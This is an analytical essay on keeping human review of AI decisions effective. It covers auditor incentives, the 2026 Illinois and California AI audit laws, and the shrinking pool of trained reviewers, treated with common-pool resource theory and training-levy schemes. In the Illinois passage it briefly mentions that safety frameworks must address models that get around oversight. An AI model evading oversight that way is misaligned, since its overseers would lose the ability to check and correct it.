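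The greatest weakness of the vigilant incentive is that the government has to discover what the regulators missed. If it finds only one miss in four, a poor regulator keeps three-quarters of its fees, and the fee must be above 4 instead of 1 for good work to be more profitable than poor work. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own capacity to monitor companies.

The detection rates in this model do not apply to lenders, but the argument about payment does. An inspector who earned a bonus for each lapse would earn nothing from lenders with excellent reviewers and might exaggerate small faults. Judging inspectors by the number of violations they find would create the same incentive even without a bonus. A lender's inspector should instead earn a steady fee and lose it if a second team, planting its own errors, finds a lapse the inspector missed.

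### The audit laws of 2026

American states have begun to build an auditing system for AI, but none of three new laws requires anyone to test human review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that SB 315, signed on 6 July, makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report.

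The audits concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law does not cover a lender that uses AI to refuse applicants. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of its yearly revenue.

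The auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". The audits could therefore cover human review indirectly. Under the state senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework must address risks from a company's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight. If a company promised in its framework that people would check the work of its AI research agents, the auditor would have to ask whether they did, though a company could avoid this by promising less.

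That version also forbids any financial interest between auditor and company, and payments that depend on the audit's result. It still lets the company choose its auditor, so the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year.

California's SB 813 creates something closer to a label. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the findings. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, poor standards and false statements.

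Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations, and a California Senate press release calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have given a role to a new state commission and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards when it designates assessors, but it does not set a safety standard that companies must meet. Two designated organisations could therefore test different things, and customers would have trouble comparing their results.

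A company has one practical reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A lender could value this even if no borrower had heard of the scheme. The law does not mention human review, so an assessor could examine a credit-scoring model thoroughly without checking whether human reviewers catch its errors.

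A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform a "covered AI audit". They may not audit their own work or assign staff who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had a significant role in the audited matter. Their reports must state what they did not or could not examine, and anyone can report misconduct. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier version barred auditors from taking one for 12 months afterward. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

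AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the AI system controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's new law on dismissals requires a person to corroborate some decisions that rely primarily on software. An audit of that corroboration would presumably qualify, and a good auditor would ask whether the person really examined the evidence. But neither law requires an employer to commission such an audit.

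## Human oversight capacity as a shared resource

A mandate, label or binding agreement can make lenders want effective review, but lenders also need people who can catch an AI's mistakes. They all hire from the same labour market, and there can be too few qualified reviewers if each lender leaves the training to others.

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and where one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Fish in the open sea are the usual example. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying communities that manage such resources themselves, without selling them off or handing them to the state.

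### Which parts of oversight are shared

Regulators' attention fits the definition well. Any lender can ask for guidance or dispute a fine, and an inspector who spends a week on lender A has a week less for lender B. An auditor's time is also limited, but auditors can raise their fees or turn clients away, so their time is closer to an ordinary private service.

Experienced reviewers are a less obvious shared resource, since each works for one lender at a time. A lender can't reserve the reviewers it has trained, because a rival that trained nobody can offer them a higher salary. Lenders therefore share the industry's whole stock of trained people. Each lender controls its own junior posts, but those posts supply new reviewers to all lenders.

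Gary Becker argued in 1964 that this need not lead to too little training. Learning skills that many employers want raises a trainee's future pay, so the trainee should be willing to pay for the training by accepting a low starting salary. But juniors have rent to pay, minimum-wage laws limit how low salaries can go, and few people will sacrifice years of income to learn a job they expect AI to take over.

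### How the pool runs down

Suppose ten lenders employ 100 experienced reviewers between them, and a tenth of them leave the profession every year. Each lender hires one junior a year, who takes three years to learn the job, so ten new reviewers replace the ten who leave.

An experienced reviewer is worth 0.1 a year more than their salary to the lender that employs them, or 1 over an average ten-year career, ignoring discounting. If a newly trained reviewer is equally likely to work for any of the ten lenders, the lender that trained them can expect to gain only 0.1. It will train a junior only if doing so costs less than 0.1.

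Before AI, training could easily have been cheap enough for each lender to do it. Juniors handled routine cases while they learned, so a lender might have spent only 0.05 more on each junior than their work was worth, which is less than the 0.1 it gained from training them. Once AI handles the routine cases, juniors contribute much less, and the net cost might rise to 0.5. Training a junior would still be worth 1 to the industry, but the lender that paid for it would get back only 0.1, so all ten lenders would stop hiring juniors and recruit experienced reviewers from each other.

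| Years after lenders stop hiring juniors | Experienced reviewers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 7 | 59 |
| 10 | 43 |

At first the pool doesn't shrink, because juniors already in training continue to qualify. If effective review takes six reviewers per lender, the ten lenders need 60, and the pool first falls below that in year 7. Suppose a new law in year 10 makes every lender want effective review. All ten start hiring juniors again, but none of these juniors qualifies until year 13. By year 12 only 35 reviewers are left, enough for five lenders, and the pool does not get back above 60 until year 17. Until then, some lenders can comply only by hiring reviewers away from others. Higher salaries may bring a few people out of retirement, but juniors will still take just as long to qualify.

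The result depends on how often reviewers change employers. A lender would pay for the training on its own if it expected to keep a reviewer for more than half of their career, or if it was large enough to employ more than half of the industry's reviewers.

### Signs of strain

There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, a gap that was 15% a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced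 workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that AI now does the routine, checkable tasks that used to justify entry-level posts, as in the lending example. In a summary of their findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentoring. Employers may therefore be offering fewer junior posts even as they want more of the experienced workers those posts train.

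The researchers stress that these patterns do not prove that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. According to a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. None of these findings is specific to reviewers. If AI is reducing the number of future reviewers, the shortage of experienced ones would probably take several years to appear.

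In software, review is already falling behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. It reached the goal after about ten months.

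The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that software reviewed grew from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Each reviewer was doing about as much careful work as before, and most of the extra load went to software or to approvals without comment.

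This is a commons problem inside one firm. The company measured engineers by the changes they completed, but their colleagues had to check those changes. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A company's managers can impose these rules on its engineers, but competing lenders have no common manager who could do the same.

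The reduction in human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious errors, or automated reviewers caught them instead. These two measures could also miss problems that take longer to appear. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may see smaller productivity gains and less strain on reviewers.

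According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), pull requests at many organisations are arriving faster than people can review them, and developers disagree about whether people should remain part of the process. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Employees at a firm with that rule get no practice in reviewing, so if the firm later drops the rule, it will have to hire people who learned to review elsewhere.

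### When reviewers lose their skills

The pool can also get worse without anyone leaving. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when AI does the work. Skill runs from 0 to 1. If the person always delegates a share *p* of their tasks, skill eventually settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp),

where Δ measures how strongly skill fades without practice. If Δ is 2, someone who delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33.

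Suppose a person delegates more tasks to an AI whenever it does better than they do, and fewer whenever it does worse. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. When the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, the person loses all skill if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks. When both start at 0.8, the limit is 11%. Relying on AI can improve the person's results at first but later leave them worse off than if they had never used it.

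These numbers illustrate the model rather than predict how fast real reviewers would lose their skills. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and their main version assumes people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. But the model suggests that a lender should fix the share of cases its reviewers handle without AI, instead of letting them delegate as much as they like. In 2013, America's aviation regulator similarly urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills.

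### Ostrom's design principles

In 1990, Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to distinguish long-lasting systems for managing shared resources from failed ones. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies of the principles, mostly about forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture. It also split three of the principles in two and recorded which of the resulting eleven were present in 77 cases. The totals in the table differ because many case descriptions did not cover every principle.

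| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users take part in making the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitoring | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
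| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Government accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Several nested levels of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common in the successes, although the difference for nested levels was not significant at the 5% level. The table does not show that adopting the principles causes success, because a community that already works well together may find it easier to appoint monitors and settle disputes. In one group of Indian forests, by contrast, guards were more common where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage.

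Suppose the ten lenders tried to apply these principles to a joint scheme for training reviewers.

**Boundaries.** Lenders usually need licences, so it would be easy to list the members. It would be harder to keep the shared pool of reviewers within the group, because trained reviewers can leave for insurers or software companies that contribute nothing. Lenders could agree not to hire each other's reviewers, but such agreements hold down pay and are usually illegal in the United States. In 2010, the Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies over similar agreements.

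**Rules fitted to conditions.** The number of juniors each lender trains should depend on how much review its business needs. The number of decisions its AI makes, which software can count, is a better basis than the number of reviewers it employs. Under a rule based on reviewers, a lender that had dismissed them all would not have to train anyone. Under a rule based on decisions, a lender with four times as many decisions would train four times as many juniors, which would also keep costs roughly in proportion to benefits.

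**Participation.** Lenders, who know more about reviewers' work than most regulators do, could write the rules through a trade association. But Cox and colleagues cite critics who warn that powerful locals or outside officials can take over a process that looks participatory, and the largest lenders could do the same. Reviewers should have a say because the rules affect their careers. Applicants should too, though they would be harder to organise.

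**Monitoring.** The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. In one Nepalese forest, villagers paid and supervised the guards themselves. In another, where the local authority paid the guards and villagers did not supervise them, people had begun to take too much wood. Lenders could probably monitor the training of reviewers in the same way as the first group of villagers, because a shortage of reviewers would hurt all of them and each would want to know whether the others were doing their share. But lenders should not be trusted to monitor the quality of review, because an inspector who answered to them would have a reason to overlook wrongful refusals, much as the auditors in Gujarat overlooked pollution.

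Under graduated sanctions, a lender that trained too few juniors might first receive a warning, then pay a surcharge and eventually lose access to joint courses. This is practical if the members agree to it by contract. It is also more forgiving than a grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after one violation. Ostrom and her colleagues found no self-organised system in which users relied on a grim trigger.

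**Conflict resolution.** Lenders would argue about whether a junior who had spent three years watching an AI had learned to review. An arbitrator with experience of the job could settle these disputes much faster than a court. Companies already use arbitration for many commercial disputes, so competing lenders should have little difficulty applying this principle.

The right to organise is much less certain because of antitrust law. Joint training courses carry much less legal risk than a rule about how many people each member must hire, and such a rule might need a law to protect it.

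**Nested levels.** Each lender could limit its reviewers' workload, an industry body could organise training, and a national regulator could test the results. Countries could then recognise each other's qualifications. Financial regulation already works at several levels, so this arrangement is plausible for lenders, but the evidence for it is the weakest in the table.

### Talking and punishing

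Ostrom also tested cooperation in the laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), the "covenants" are agreements that people reach by talking, and the "swords" are fines they can impose on each other. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that yielded less per token as the group invested more in it. A group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the shared resource. Standard theory predicted that groups would put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more.

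Repeated face-to-face discussion raised earnings substantially, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Players who could fine each other but not talk used the resource less wastefully, but they imposed so many fines that their net earnings fell. The most successful groups talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines. They achieved 90% of the best possible result after subtracting the cost of the fines.

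*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which fines did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not players could talk. Communication was significantly more effective. The two experiments differ on whether fines add anything to an agreement, but neither gives much support for relying on fines alone.

An outside rule with weak enforcement can work less well than letting people talk to each other. In an experiment in Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues asked villagers who depended on local forests to decide how much time to spend harvesting. Villagers who faced a limit set from outside, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, harvested more than those who could discuss their decisions. Similarly, a training quota that a regulator imposed but rarely checked might achieve less than one the lenders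 had worked out together.

These results are encouraging for a small group such as the ten lenders, who would all suffer from a shortage of reviewers. They are less relevant to wrongful refusals, because the people harmed by those would not take part in the discussions. Unlike the players in these experiments, lenders would also need legal advice about what they could discuss.

### Rivals that share the cost of training

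Lenders compete, but so do fishers who work the same waters and sell in the same market. The more serious difficulty is that a lender with plenty of reviewers may benefit when its rivals can't find enough. If the law requires review, that lender could take business from its rivals, so it might oppose a scheme to help them.

Some competing employers share the cost of training. Britain's Construction Industry Training Board, set up in 1964, collects a levy from building firms and pays grants to those that train workers. In the lending example, each lender could pay 0.5 a year into a fund that paid 0.5 for every junior hired. Training a junior would then cost a lender nothing extra, so even an expected gain of 0.1 would make it worthwhile. Once the pool stabilised at 100 reviewers, each lender would gain 1 a year from its ten reviewers and pay 0.5 for the scheme.

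Professional football instead uses compensation payments. Under rules that FIFA introduced in 2001, a club that signs a young player from another country usually has to compensate the clubs that trained him. If a lender that hired a newly qualified reviewer had to pay about 0.45 to the lender that trained them, training would just pay for itself, and the reviewer would still be worth 1 to the new employer. But such a fee could lower reviewers' salaries or make it harder for them to change jobs, so a levy seems fairer to them.

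Other rules limit how much work people who are already qualified can take on. American regulations allow a technician to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides by microscope in 24 hours. A laboratory that receives more slides than its technicians are allowed to screen has to find more technicians or send the work elsewhere. A similar limit on loan reviews would prevent lenders from responding to a shortage of reviewers by giving each one more cases. It would not ensure that reviewers used the extra time well, and it would make the shortage more obvious without reducing it unless more reviewers were trained.

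### Slow training and fast software

Ostrom's principles come mostly from local resources whose users had years to adjust their rules. AI companies sell the same software worldwide and can release a better version within months. Sudden changes can strain even long-established arrangements. Cox and colleagues mention communities that had managed forests successfully until timber markets disrupted them.

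Reviewers are often tied to one country, even when the software they check is used in many. A loan reviewer needs to know a country's language, its laws and how people there earn their living, so a national training scheme could cover most of the people able to review that country's loans. But software engineers can review code from almost anywhere, so a country that paid to train them would also be training them for foreign companies. An effective scheme for engineers would need members in several countries.

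Speed is harder to deal with, because AI may make reviewers unnecessary before they have repaid the cost of training them. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that this happens, training takes three years, and a junior has a 10% chance each year of leaving the profession. A new junior is then worth about 0.59 to the industry, more than the 0.5 that training costs. If the yearly chance that AI makes reviewers unnecessary is 10% instead, the junior is worth only 0.38. Above the break-even chance of just under 7%, the lenders would be right to stop training even if they decided together, unless reviewers had value beyond what lenders earn from them.

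The lenders could be wrong about how fast AI will improve, and in the example it took seven years to rebuild the pool of reviewers. They could insure against this by keeping a smaller pool. Maintaining 60 reviewers takes six new juniors a year and costs the industry 3 instead of 5. That is still enough reviewers for every lender to review its decisions effectively.

States that delegate military decisions to AI have a stronger reason than lenders to maintain the human skills needed to check the software, whatever their rivals do. Rival states do not normally hire each other's officers, so a state that trains people in these skills keeps most of the benefit.
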